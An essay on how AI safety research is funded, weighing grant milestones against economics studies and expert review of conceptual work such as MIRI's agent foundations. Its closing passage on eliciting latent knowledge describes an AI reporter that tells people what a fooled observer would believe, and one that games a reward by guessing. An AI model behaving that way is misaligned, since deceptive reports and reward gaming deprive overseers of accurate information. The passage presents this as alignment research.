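The grants give a more mixed picture than the list of preferences. Jake Mendel, a member of Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, writes in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the team made $40 million in grants in 2024. Mendel expected the 2025 total to exceed $140 million. The final figure was over $150 million, according to *Coefficient Giving*, a page on which the training programme MATS advertises places with the team to its participants.

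The closest thing to an answer on how much of this went to work that is hard to score comes from an online argument that seems to date from the first half of 2026. Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, had written that jobs and funding were both biased against ambitious safety research. He thought such proposals were very hard to evaluate because they typically lack good short-term milestones. Max Nadeau, a grantmaker on Mendel's team, replied that he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek a higher degree of assurance. The recipients wanted to reduce the risk of misalignment and knew the literature on it well.

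If that year were 2025, the share would be roughly a quarter of the team's grants. The true share could be higher, since Nadeau suspected he had forgotten some grants, or lower, since many of the grants were only a few months old and may belong with the larger totals of 2026. Either way, the funder was spending about as much per year on mathematical safety research as its technical team spent in total in 2024.

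Nadeau offered the figure as a kind of upper bound on how strongly funders could be pulling researchers away from ambitious work, and said that he wanted to spend more. The bound is loose when applied to the argument about milestones, because his category is mathematical research, much of which a proof assistant can check. It leaves out anyone who works on the philosophical problems that Wei Dai lists, and probably the team that studies goals, unless that team turned its question into a theorem.

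Shares of money can also mislead in the other direction, by understating how much effort goes into conceptual research. Conceptual researchers need little beyond salaries, while experiments on large models also need computing power. Suppose a conceptual researcher costs $200,000 a year and an experimental one $500,000. If the field had equal numbers of each, conceptual research would get only 29% of the money. Counting people would measure effort better, but funders mostly publish dollar amounts.

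Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. These totals cover much more than the technical team's research grants, and they aren't broken down by research area.

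The largest grant was to Resolution, a new non-profit. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to it in July 2026. Resolution brings together researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. It aims to work out, in advance, theoretical reasons to expect advanced AI systems to behave well. No large organisation of this kind existed before. Coefficient Giving also reports recommending more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and runs benchmarks.

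*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Resolution gets a base of $108 million, and that the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The hiring condition is still a proxy, and it could reward an organisation for growing faster than it should. But unlike a research milestone, it doesn't push the researchers towards one question rather than another, and a finding that alignment is very hard, which Resolution counts among its possible results, would not in itself cost them the money.

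Resolution chose theory partly because theory is easier to check, so it would be premature to call this a victory for conceptual research. Its founders want AI systems to do much of the work, and think proofs will help them separate real progress from false progress. They say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But they also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they list agent foundations, the study of what agents and goals are, among the areas that interest them. The team that studies goals could plausibly find a place there, and would have a better chance if its definitions led to theorems.

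Public funding provides less evidence. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund of that name awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, at £50,000 to £1 million each. It was open to researchers from fields as different as computer science and cognitive science. OpenAI, one of its backers, gave $7.5 million, and the company's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* mentions supporting conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies. But these totals don't show how much conceptual work the fund supported. The UK AI Security Institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

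ARIA's main programme, Safeguarded AI, has moved from a distant goal towards work that people can test now. In May 2026 ARIA revised the programme's aims to concentrate on tools for mathematical assurance and on cybersecurity, and asked applicants which security-critical systems they could verify today. ARIA gave the rapid progress of AI as its reason for the change of strategy, and there is no sign that a missed milestone prompted it.

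Abstract and ambitious research can now attract very large sums if it is mathematical, but there is much less evidence of funding for conceptual research that is not mathematical. These figures therefore don't support the claim that only scorable research gets funded. They suggest a slightly different divide from the one critics usually describe, between mathematical research and other conceptual research.

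### Other causes of the same pattern

Even if conceptual research gets less money and attention than it should, milestones are only one possible reason, and several others would produce much the same figures.

Besides grant milestones, pay at AI companies is an obvious reason researchers might move towards measurable problems. Braun thinks Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher, could earn more than ten times as much by joining a company and doing less ambitious work. Changing the terms of a grant wouldn't close a gap like that. The founders of Resolution say safety research inside the companies has itself narrowed to too few lines of work, most of them purely experimental, and they blame the pull of urgent problems. They were recruiting against those companies at the time, so they had an interest in saying so, but several of them had worked at the companies or alongside them. Company researchers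 don't live on grants, so if they also drift towards measurable work, grant milestones can't be the whole explanation.

Grantmakers' knowledge also affects what gets funded, and Mendel's hiring offers something close to a before-and-after comparison. Nadeau says that if Mendel hadn't joined, the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in theory and interpretability. Mendel knew those fields better, so he wrote better descriptions of what the funder wanted, suggested projects nobody had proposed, and could defend grants that Nadeau would have been less comfortable defending. This is a colleague's testimony, given in support of a recruitment drive while the whole budget was growing, so it can't show how large the change was. But it is more specific than any comparable evidence about milestones.

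Mendel makes the same point about what his team still leaves out. If the team isn't funding something a reader wishes it would, he writes, there is a good chance it lacks either the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. A commenter on his post thinks most of the funder's grantmakers don't have a good technical understanding of the hard parts of alignment.

Staff time may matter more than money. Coefficient Giving still describes it as its main constraint, and in late 2025 Mendel's team had three people investigating grants for a budget of over $140 million. Money seems less scarce there than arguments about milestones usually assume when they treat funding for a jailbreak team as leaving less for a team that studies goals. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, said it could spend substantially more than $40 million if the applications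 were good enough.

When time is scarce, measurable research has an advantage even if nobody asks for a milestone. Suppose an investigator needs ten hours to judge a proposal with a clear test of success and thirty to judge a conceptual one. In 300 hours she can judge thirty of the first kind or ten of the second, so the average conceptual proposal would have to be three times as valuable to justify the time it takes. She could therefore end up favouring measurable work even if she had no bias towards it and unlimited money to give away.

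Investigators can save those thirty hours by trusting an applicant's reputation. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after the first conversation. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Neither had to offer a benchmark score to get funding. Relying on reputation helps well-known people with abstract ideas but not unknown ones, which was the complaint about DARPA's early funding of AI.

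There may also be too few people to fund. Coefficient Giving thinks that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution acknowledges a shortage of experienced researchers who could found new teams, and worries that its own hiring will worsen it. If hardly any capable people apply to do conceptual work, a funder can drop every milestone and see little change.

All of these explanations partly follow from the critics' explanation rather than competing with it. If Wentworth is right, researchers like Alice left the field years ago because they had nothing to show, and their absence now looks like a shortage of applicants. Mendel's team looks for people who could succeed in a research career, and most evaluators will have learned to recognise research with tangible results because they made their own careers in a field that rewards it. Past pressure to show results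 could therefore be shaping today's grants even where no current contract contains a milestone.

The causes also multiply, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes. In a hypothetical case, 80 people would like to do conceptual research. Half of them take jobs at companies. Evaluators feel able to judge only half of the remaining 40, and a compulsory milestone deters half of those 20, so ten people end up with grants. If the funder dropped the milestone, there would be 20. There would also be 20 if it kept the milestone and either hired evaluators who could judge everyone or matched the companies' salaries. Each reform alone doubles the number, so a critic who had tried only one could easily conclude that it had removed the main obstacle, even though all three are needed to get back to 80.

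Isolating the effect of milestones would require two calls for proposals that differ in little else. ARIA came close to this by accident in 2026, when it made the measurement question on its seed application form stricter. Someone could compare the proposals submitted under each form, including those ARIA rejected, to see whether conceptual projects became rarer. The comparison would be imperfect because ARIA also allowed longer projects the second time and didn't limit the later form to the same subject. A funder could get a cleaner answer by randomly assigning applicants one of the two versions of the question.

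## Whether research goes better with milestones or without them

Economists have run experiments that randomly assign people to work under different terms, though the participants managed imaginary lemonade stands rather than safety projects. They have also studied real grants with strict and lenient terms in medicine and energy. The results support tolerating early failure more strongly than they support eliminating tests.

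### Why early success can be the wrong thing to pay for

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) works out the cheapest contract that will get somebody to try something new. His model has two periods, which could be the two years of a grant, and each ends in success or failure. In each year the researcher can idle, use a familiar method whose chance of success everyone knows, or try a new method. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but one success would show that it is better than the familiar one. The funder sees the results but not which option the researcher chose.

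Suppose, using invented numbers, that the familiar method succeeds half the time, while the new method has a 35% chance of always working and otherwise never works. A researcher who sticks to the familiar method can expect one success in two years. One who starts with the new method, and returns to the familiar one if it fails, can expect 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 successes. The funder should therefore slightly prefer that the researcher start with the new method. The table gives the average number of successes for which the researcher gets paid under five contracts.

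| What the funder pays for | Familiar method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success in either year | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| Success in the first year only | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Success in the second year only | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| Success in either year, but the grant ends after a first-year failure | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Success in the second year only, and the grant ends after a first-year failure | 0.25 | 0.35 |

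If every success earns the same reward, the new method is only slightly better, so a little extra work or a dislike of risk would deter the researcher from using it. A reward for first-year success makes the familiar method clearly better. Rewarding only second-year success makes the new method much better, because the researcher loses nothing by failing in the first year and will know by the second which method to use.

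Manso's best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for success in the first year, and pays more to someone who fails and then succeeds than to someone who succeeds and then fails. It may even pay for an early failure, if failing is better evidence of having tried the new method than succeeding twice. In the example, people who use the new method are 1.3 times as likely as the others to fail in the first year (65% against 50%) and 1.4 times as likely to succeed twice (35% against 25%), so the funder does better to reward two successes. If the new method had only a 30% chance of working, they would be 1.4 times as likely to fail in the first year and 1.2 times as likely to succeed twice. A funder who still wanted people to try it, perhaps because other teams would learn from it, might then find it cheaper to pay for the failure.

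The threat of ending the grant discourages idling, but it also drives people back to the familiar method, which is less likely to fail in the first year. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the researcher is more tempted to idle or to play safe. The threat has little benefit for someone like Alice, who works hard whatever the terms.

Manso also considers the case where the funder can judge the first year's work but the researcher can't. To get exploration, the funder has to share its judgement, because otherwise the researcher doesn't know whether to drop the new method. The funder doesn't penalize the researcher if the judgement is bad. A milestone usually combines feedback with a penalty, because it shows a team how it is doing and also determines whether the team gets paid. In this model, exploration always requires the feedback, but penalizing poor early results can prevent it.

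The researcher also has to believe the funder's promise to be patient. Manso shows that a funder who can commit only to one period at a time must pay more for exploration, and in some cases can't get it however much they pay. He retells the story of a Bank of America team set up to try out new services in 25 branches, with a target failure rate of 30%. In its first year, only 10% of its experiments failed. The team didn't trust the bank to tolerate failure, despite the target. Its leader explained that "if we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

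### Selling lemonade in the wrong place

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory at Harvard Business School with a computer game. Each player ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds and chose its location, its price, and the colour, sugar and lemon content of the drink, with more than six million possible combinations. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent recipe for the business district, and small changes to it brought small gains. The best location was the school, but a player who moved there had to change most of the recipe before the move paid off.

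The economists assigned players to contracts at random. Payments were in "francs", worth a cent each.

| Contract | Players | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a round, whatever happens | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds | 47 | just over 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten rounds if profits are below 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
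| The same, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 78 | 65% |

Players paid only for the last ten rounds spent 82% of the first ten away from the business district, compared with 51% for those who shared profits from the start. Their profits in the last round were also higher, at 140 francs compared with 111. Among the players who shared profits throughout, the more cautious were less likely to find the best strategy, which is worrying if the choice of safety research depends on who can get through a bad year.

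The fixed wage is the closest the game comes to having no milestones, and its results are mixed. Players on a fixed wage lost nothing by exploring, but they explored less, and less systematically, than players with a late reward. Only 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of players with a late reward. They did somewhat better than players who shared profits from the start, but the difference in location was only marginally significant and the difference in profits was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a late test works better than an early test or none, but only weak evidence that no test works better than an early one.

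The last two rows give more support to critics of milestones. The three groups with a late reward had the same contract except for the terms on early termination. The threat of termination cut the share who found the best location from about 80% to 45%, and adding a modest payment for those terminated recovered more than half of that loss. A funder could do the same at little cost by promising a few months' salary to any team whose funding it ends early.

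However, Ederer and Manso point out that the harm depends on where they set the threshold. A player could earn 800 francs in ten rounds without exploring, so the safe way to survive was to stay in the business district. A milestone that a team can meet with familiar methods has the same fault. A milestone that a team could meet only by exploring, such as a written comparison of two approaches it has never used, might have the opposite effect, though the experiment didn't test one.

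The game lasted about an hour, and players earned $24 on average. They had no reason to care about lemonade, whereas many researchers care about their subject and might explore harder on a fixed salary than these players did. The computer showed players their exact profit after every round, so even the group with no early penalty had excellent early information, as it should under Manso's theory.

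A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University has registered a *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* that tests the fixed wage, the profit share and the late reward. It began in March 2025, with a planned end in April 2026. If the result for the late reward holds in another country, the case for late tests will rest on more than one small student experiment. However, the replication leaves out the threat of early termination, the condition that bears most directly on milestones.

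### Patient money for exceptional scientists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) is the best-known comparison of real funding terms. It compared American medical researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists of similar achievement funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI, a private charity, supports selected scientists for long periods and lets them change direction. The NIH, the main public funder, mostly gives grants for specified projects, with shorter review cycles and deliverables that the scientist defines in advance.

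They gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled people HHMI would choose, and compared how each group's work changed over time, so that a lasting difference in talent wouldn't distort the result. The HHMI investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also had more flops, as you would expect if they were taking more risks, and their research moved into subjects new to them.

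Manso's theory predicts this result, which comes from following working scientists for years rather than students for an hour. But HHMI tries to pick scientists who are about to do something important, and it may succeed by using information that isn't in their publication records. Imagine 100 scientists with equally good records, 20 of whom will make a major discovery whoever funds them. A panel funds 20 of the 100, including ten who will make a major discovery. Half of the panel's scientists then make one, compared with one in eight of the 80 it passed over. The panel's scientists look four times as productive even though the funding had no effect.

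Comparing trends over time doesn't remove this problem, since the panel may have spotted a change that was about to happen. Nintil, a blog on the economics of science, calls the reported effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true". It also notes that HHMI supports a narrow elite, and that Azoulay himself is unsure how far the model would scale. A scientist with a strong record has already shown that she can find good problems without supervision. A funder of conceptual safety research will often deal with people who haven't had the chance to show that, in a field where a strong record is harder to recognise.

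The HHMI results also don't isolate the effect of milestones. Compared with NIH grantees, HHMI investigators get longer support, more tolerance of failure, more freedom, different feedback and often more money. If the longer support explains the better results, a funder could get the same benefit and keep its milestones.

### What happens to risky grants at renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) avoid some of this confusion by studying a single kind of grant, the NIH's standard project grant (R01), which comes up for renewal in open competition. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, they examined 103,164 R01 cycles between 1980 and 2015 and asked whether riskier grants were less likely to be renewed.

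Because there is no agreed way to measure risk in science, they used four measures, all based on the papers that a grant produced. They compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, allowing for differences between investigators, institutions and grants. The renewal rate was 9.5 percentage points lower for the riskiest grants when risk meant a spread of outcomes, with both great successes and complete failures. It was 11.1 points lower for work that overturned earlier research instead of building on it, 6.9 points lower for scientists who moved away from their own previous work, and 4 points lower for those whose work differed from their peers'. Depending on the measure, the riskiest grants were between a tenth and a quarter less likely to be renewed.

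Novelty, which the two economists measured separately, was associated with higher renewal rates, so review panels apparently didn't mind new ideas. Scientists seem to have lost renewals because their results were unreliable, which is closer to the complaint about milestones than a general charge of conservatism would be. The penalty was also larger in newer research areas and for less experienced investigators, a combination that describes much of AI safety.

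Panels can be right to penalize risk, since some risky projects fail because they were bad ideas and should lose their funding. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this possibility seriously but suspect that panels penalize risk too heavily. Part of their evidence is that, among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to papers that inventors cited more often in patents. If panels held all grants to the same standard, one might expect the risky grants they renewed to do no better than the rest. The difference suggests that risky grants had to meet a higher standard, though it could also mean that risky work in medicine is more likely to lead to patents.

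The study's measures infer a project's risk from how it turned out, so a low-risk project that went badly can look high-risk. The public data also cover only applications that won funding, so they can't show whether a scientist who lost a grant was refused renewal by the panel or had changed direction and never applied for it. The study finds a strong association between risk and losing the grant in a system that judges people on recent results, but it can't show how much of that association the panels caused.

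### Managers who move the target

Defenders of milestones can cite ARPA-E, an agency of the US Department of Energy modelled on DARPA, which funds energy technologies too risky for private investors. The Department of Energy (2025) says that the agency's projects face "strict technical and commercialization milestones" so that it can account for its money and move it quickly to the most promising technologies. In practice the milestones are less strict than this description suggests, which may be their main strength.

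Milestones can be fixed or revisable. With a fixed milestone, the target, date and test stay as agreed at signing, and a miss has the agreed consequence. With a revisable one, the funder and the team may change any of these as they learn more. The jailbreak team's limit of 25 successful prompts out of 500 would be fixed if the funder stopped paying at 26, and revisable if the two sides could agree in June that the 500 prompts were out of date and write a new set.

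The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of an official assessment of the agency, describes how ARPA-E revises milestones. Awards average $2.3 million, and every quarter a programme director meets each team, goes over its data and rates the project green, yellow or red. If the team has missed a milestone, the director tries to find out why, and may lower, postpone or drop a target that proved too ambitious. If the team has met its milestone, the director considers whether it was too easy, and may make later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any kind of revision is probably higher, because the agency's database didn't count changes to existing targets.

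Few projects lost their funding. The chapter reports 25 early terminations among 440 completed projects, but elsewhere it counts only 234 completed projects, so the rate was between 6% and 11%. Most of the terminated projects were rated red when they ended, usually after failing to meet milestones. But a third of red projects had improved by the next quarter, and some finished despite several red quarters in a row. A rule that automatically closed any project after two red quarters would have ended those projects too.

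Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, analysed the agency's internal records to test whether these interventions helped. They found that managers often changed projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that managers had shortened or cut produced fewer short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up the same size. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that hands-on management can make public research money more productive if the funder is willing to take big risks at the start.

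ARPA-E does seem to take such risks. According to the National Academies, about half of its projects would not have been funded if it had picked the applications with the highest review scores, and between two applications with the same average score, managers tended to choose the one that reviewers disagreed about. There was no sign that the projects chosen this way had done worse, though few projects had finished. ARPA-E is thus more lenient than NIH panels when it decides what to fund, but it then monitors the projects closely.

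This evidence is weaker on milestones than it looks because all the projects had them, so there is no group without them to compare. The finding about shortened projects could be explained by managers correctly identifying the weak ones. It could be explained equally well by a team planning for three years, losing the third, and having little to show because its best results were still to come. Comparing a shortened project with another of the same final size doesn't show which explanation is right, because the other team may have planned for two years from the start.

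The ratings have a similar problem. Earlier work by the same two researchers found that milestone changes and quarterly ratings were correlated, but a project's rating can turn green because the project has improved or because somebody has lowered the target. To tell which happened, the agency would need to record why it changed each milestone.

Comparisons from outside AI safety help a little. Physics Today reports a study in which start-ups with ARPA-E awards obtained more patents than any of the comparison groups. Goldstein, one of the researchers, said that they were patenting at twice the rate after their award, after allowing for other known influences. But an award brings money, advice and prestige as well as milestones, and patents are an odd measure of success for most safety research.

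### The price of being able to revise

Allowing milestones to be revised saves good projects that had bad targets, but may also save bad projects. How well this works depends on who decides which milestones to revise. Suppose a funder has 100 projects, 20 of them good. All 80 bad projects miss their milestones, but so do eight of the good ones, because their teams had to set targets before they knew enough. If the milestones are fixed, the funder stops all 88.

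If a manager reviews every missed milestone and judges each project correctly three times out of four, she saves six of the eight good projects and keeps 20 bad ones going. That is a little over three bad projects for each good one, which is acceptable if a success is worth a lot. If her judgement is no better than a coin toss, she is in effect exempting a random half of the teams that miss, which saves four good projects and keeps 40 bad ones, or ten for each.

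ARPA-E's directors are well placed to judge. They all have research doctorates in science or engineering, they manage projects in areas they usually chose themselves, and they look at measurements of things like battery output. The arrangement doesn't seem to depend on one person knowing the project from the start, since about 70% of projects changed director at least once and the National Academies found no evidence that this harmed them.

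Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues say this model suits "mission-oriented research on nascent S-curves". An S-curve plots a technology's performance against time or effort. Performance improves slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levels off. A technology on a nascent S-curve is still in the slow early stage. Robustness to jailbreaks could reasonably be plotted this way. The team that studies goals is at an earlier stage, because it would first have to decide what to measure.

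### Which feature made the difference

It is tempting to add these studies up and call the total evidence for or against milestones, but they varied different things.

| Study | What differed | Did chance assign it? | How the study judged results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ederer and Manso, pay | Whether and when pay depended on profit | Yes | Location and profit |
| Ederer and Manso, early end | Tolerance of early failure | Yes | Location |
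| Azoulay and colleagues, HHMI | Length, tolerance, freedom, deliverables and the people chosen | No | Citations |
| Azoulay and Greenblatt | Riskiness of work under one kind of grant | No | Renewal |
| Goldstein and Kearney | Managers' changes to budgets and timelines | No | Short-term research outputs |

Tolerance of early failure has the best support, with a clear theory, a randomised experiment in which almost nothing else varied, and field evidence that at least points the same way. Funders can combine it with milestones, as long as they respond to an early miss with a conversation instead of ending the grant.

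The length of a grant should matter, though none of these studies isolates its effect, because in the example of the two methods the researcher can keep using a successful new method for as long as the grant lasts. Trying the new method is therefore worthwhile if its chance of working is at least 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the length of the grant in years. That is 33% for a two-year grant, 17% for five years and 9% for ten. The formula assumes that one year is enough to find out whether the method works. Where it takes four years, a five-year grant gives the researcher little more reason to try a new method than a two-year grant does in a faster subject.

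The evidence that freedom to change topic helps research is weaker. HHMI investigators had and used this freedom, but they also had many other advantages. NIH scientists who moved away from their earlier work had a lower renewal rate, which suggests that ordinary grants discourage such moves. A survey of scientists funded by an emergency programme called Fast Grants, cited by Azoulay and Greenblatt, suggests the same. Of those who answered, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands didn't constrain them. Their answers are only mild evidence that they would achieve more with that freedom.

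None of the studies here properly tests whether fixed or revisable milestones work better, though this may be the most practical choice a safety funder faces. ARPA-E's managers revised milestones when they saw a reason to, so the projects with revised milestones differed from the others from the beginning. A funder could learn more by assigning fixed or revisable milestones at random. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes an Austrian programme that already chooses its winners partly at random, from proposals that a jury considers good enough, and tells applicants in advance that it accepts failure. The lottery allows a fair comparison between scientists who got the money and scientists who didn't. To test milestones, the programme would have to fund all of them and assign the terms at random.

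Even a trial like that would need a way to measure which group did better. Every study here used a measure that people in the field broadly accept: profits for the lemonade players, patents and technical targets for energy researchers, and citations for medical scientists. Citation counts are a reasonable guide in a field with many thousands of scientists who roughly agree on what a discovery looks like, but in a small, young field they mostly reflect what the people already in it find interesting. If Wentworth is right that selection has filled alignment with people who work on easy problems, those people also decide which papers to cite. Comparing safety grants by citations would favor the grants that produced more of the usual work, and critics would be right to ignore the result.

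The laboratory evidence favours late rewards, but they run into the same difficulty, because they are better than a fixed wage only if somebody can recognise success. The jailbreak team's success is easy to recognise, so a funder could drop the first year's milestone, keep the second's, and expect to gain. For the team that studies goals, the funder may be no better able to score the result in the fifth year than in the first. If so, it would be offering something close to a fixed wage and relying on the researchers to care more about their work than the players did about the lemonade game.

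## Whether conceptual progress can be judged without a score

People have judged conceptual research without scores, and a few of them have published enough detail to show how well it went.

In a 2025 essay on using AI systems to do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, researchers have one clear quantity, such as how well a model predicts internet text, and can see whether it improves. Evaluation is less clear-cut in ordinary empirical science. Biologists have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments and mathematics correct their mistakes, and recognised experts often end up agreeing. In conceptual research, which for Carlsmith includes philosophy and futurism, people reach a view by reasoning and arguing but never get to see whether they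 were right. He considers this process a weak check because disagreements in these fields are widespread and rarely end.

On this view, much safety research without a single agreed score is ordinary science, and a funder can trust experts to judge it about as well as they judge biology. Carlsmith worries about work such as clarifying what an agent is, or comparing safety plans that nobody can test yet. He calls research conceptual if people have to rely on it before experiments can test it. He doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity, although it changed people's concepts, because experiments could test it.

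### Twelve reviewers and one institute

The best-documented attempt to judge conceptual work by expert review was Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Since 2013 MIRI had worked mainly on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would think and choose. Open Philanthropy found this work especially hard to evaluate, so it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and set up an unusually thorough review.

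Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two advisers and one or two of these outside reviewers read each of the four written papers. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed the fifth result, which MIRI hadn't written up. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

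Most of the results were about uncertainty over facts that a reasoner could in principle work out. The 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is either 7 or it isn't, so standard probability theory gives "it is 7" a probability of 0 or 1. But nobody can do the calculation, so a sensible person would say one in ten. MIRI wanted a theory that allows such answers, because an advanced AI system would often have to reason about computations too long to run.

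Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, predicted the outcome of the reviews. The table compares his forecasts, published in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), with what happened.

| Paper | Soares's chance of a "good" outside review | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs | 10% | Technically impressive |
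| A theory of approximate algorithms, in draft | 25% | Very mixed |
| Probabilities that respect logic | 20% | Not an important result |
| Probabilities that learn from patterns | 8% | Not an important result |

The paper on theorem provers did best, although Soares had given it a low chance. Its outside reviewer called it an important milestone, according to Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One adviser found it impressive but less promising for safety than most research, because future AI systems probably won't reason by proving theorems. Another adviser had much the same doubt but rated the paper about as promising as other safety research, because the case for its relevance was unusually strong if its assumptions held.

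The paper on probabilities that respect logic drew less enthusiasm. One outside reviewer raised five objections, including that the algorithm is hopelessly slow. Soares answered that the existing ideals of reasoning can't be computed at all, so a computable one is progress even if it is slow. A second outside reviewer wrote that the result's importance was largely subjective. An adviser said it didn't feel "to my aesthetic" like a deep result, but thought it very possible that they had misunderstood it.

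The reviewers may have been right about each paper and still missed the significance of the last two together. Soares agreed that neither was compelling alone. One showed how to assign probabilities that respect logic, so that two statements which can't both be true never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other showed how to learn from patterns, so that a distant digit of π is given the same probability of being 5 as of being 3. The simple methods for doing each turned out to be incompatible, which Soares found more interesting than either result. He had counted the pair as a single result, but the reviewers assessed them as two papers. In its response to the grant, MIRI (2016) reported that the two papers had led directly to a more significant result, "logical induction", which does both. This was the fifth result, which no outsider had reviewed.

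Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could fund. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave $500,000 for one year. It gave that much partly because it doubted its own assessment, and partly to recognise MIRI's early work drawing attention to the alignment problem.

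A year later Open Philanthropy gave far more, $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives two main reasons. One was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. The other was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in AI safety, and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance.

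A rough calculation supports the decision to let one enthusiastic review outweigh a dozen lukewarm ones. Suppose that 30% of qualified readers would be enthusiastic about valuable work, and 5% about worthless work. A funder who starts with even odds and hears from 12 lukewarm readers should think the work has about a 2.5% chance of being valuable. If a thirteenth reader is enthusiastic, the chance rises to about 13%. The work is still probably worthless, but a 13% chance of something very valuable can justify a larger grant. The calculation uses invented figures and assumes that readers are independent and equally able. A funder who kept looking for new reviewers until one was enthusiastic would eventually find one even for worthless work.

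### What became of the research

In 2017 MIRI also began a separate, mostly secret line of research that sought new foundations for AI that wouldn't depend on today's training methods. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He couldn't tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory.

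The agent foundations team lasted longer. MIRI (2024) announced that the team would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. AI had advanced quickly, and Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had grown more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. By then, MIRI had made policy and communications its priorities.

The advisers' main doubt about relevance has held up fairly well. In 2016 their strong consensus was that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, and MIRI's leaders later gave up on it largely for lack of time. But the advisers were judging how AI would develop, which they could do without understanding the mathematics, so their judgement leaves open whether the mathematics was good. One MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, calls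 the team "a slam dunk at the time" and says that many of its ideas have become foundational to discussions of agency. An employee is not a neutral judge, but readers can check whether other researchers' papers use those ideas.

### One side proposes and the other breaks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation, relies less on opinions about importance. Its researchers propose a solution and then look for a case where it would fail. If they find one, they change the proposal or drop it.

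They used this method on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Alice abandoned. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that predicts what cameras will show. In the standard example, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that they still show it, and the system might know this from its other calculations. People therefore train a second part of the system, the "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

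Developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" puts the system's knowledge into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most. The task is to find a training method that produces the direct translator.

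One proposal is to reward giving different answers to similar videos. Two videos can look identical even though the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers "yes" for both, while the direct translator answers "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, so the reward should favour the translator.

A reporter can exploit the reward for variety by guessing. Suppose people know that the diamond is missing in 10% of the cases that look safe. The direct translator reports a theft when the diamond is missing. A human simulator could report thefts at random in 10% of the safe-looking cases and earn the same reward. It would catch only 10% of the thefts, and 90% of its alarms would be false.

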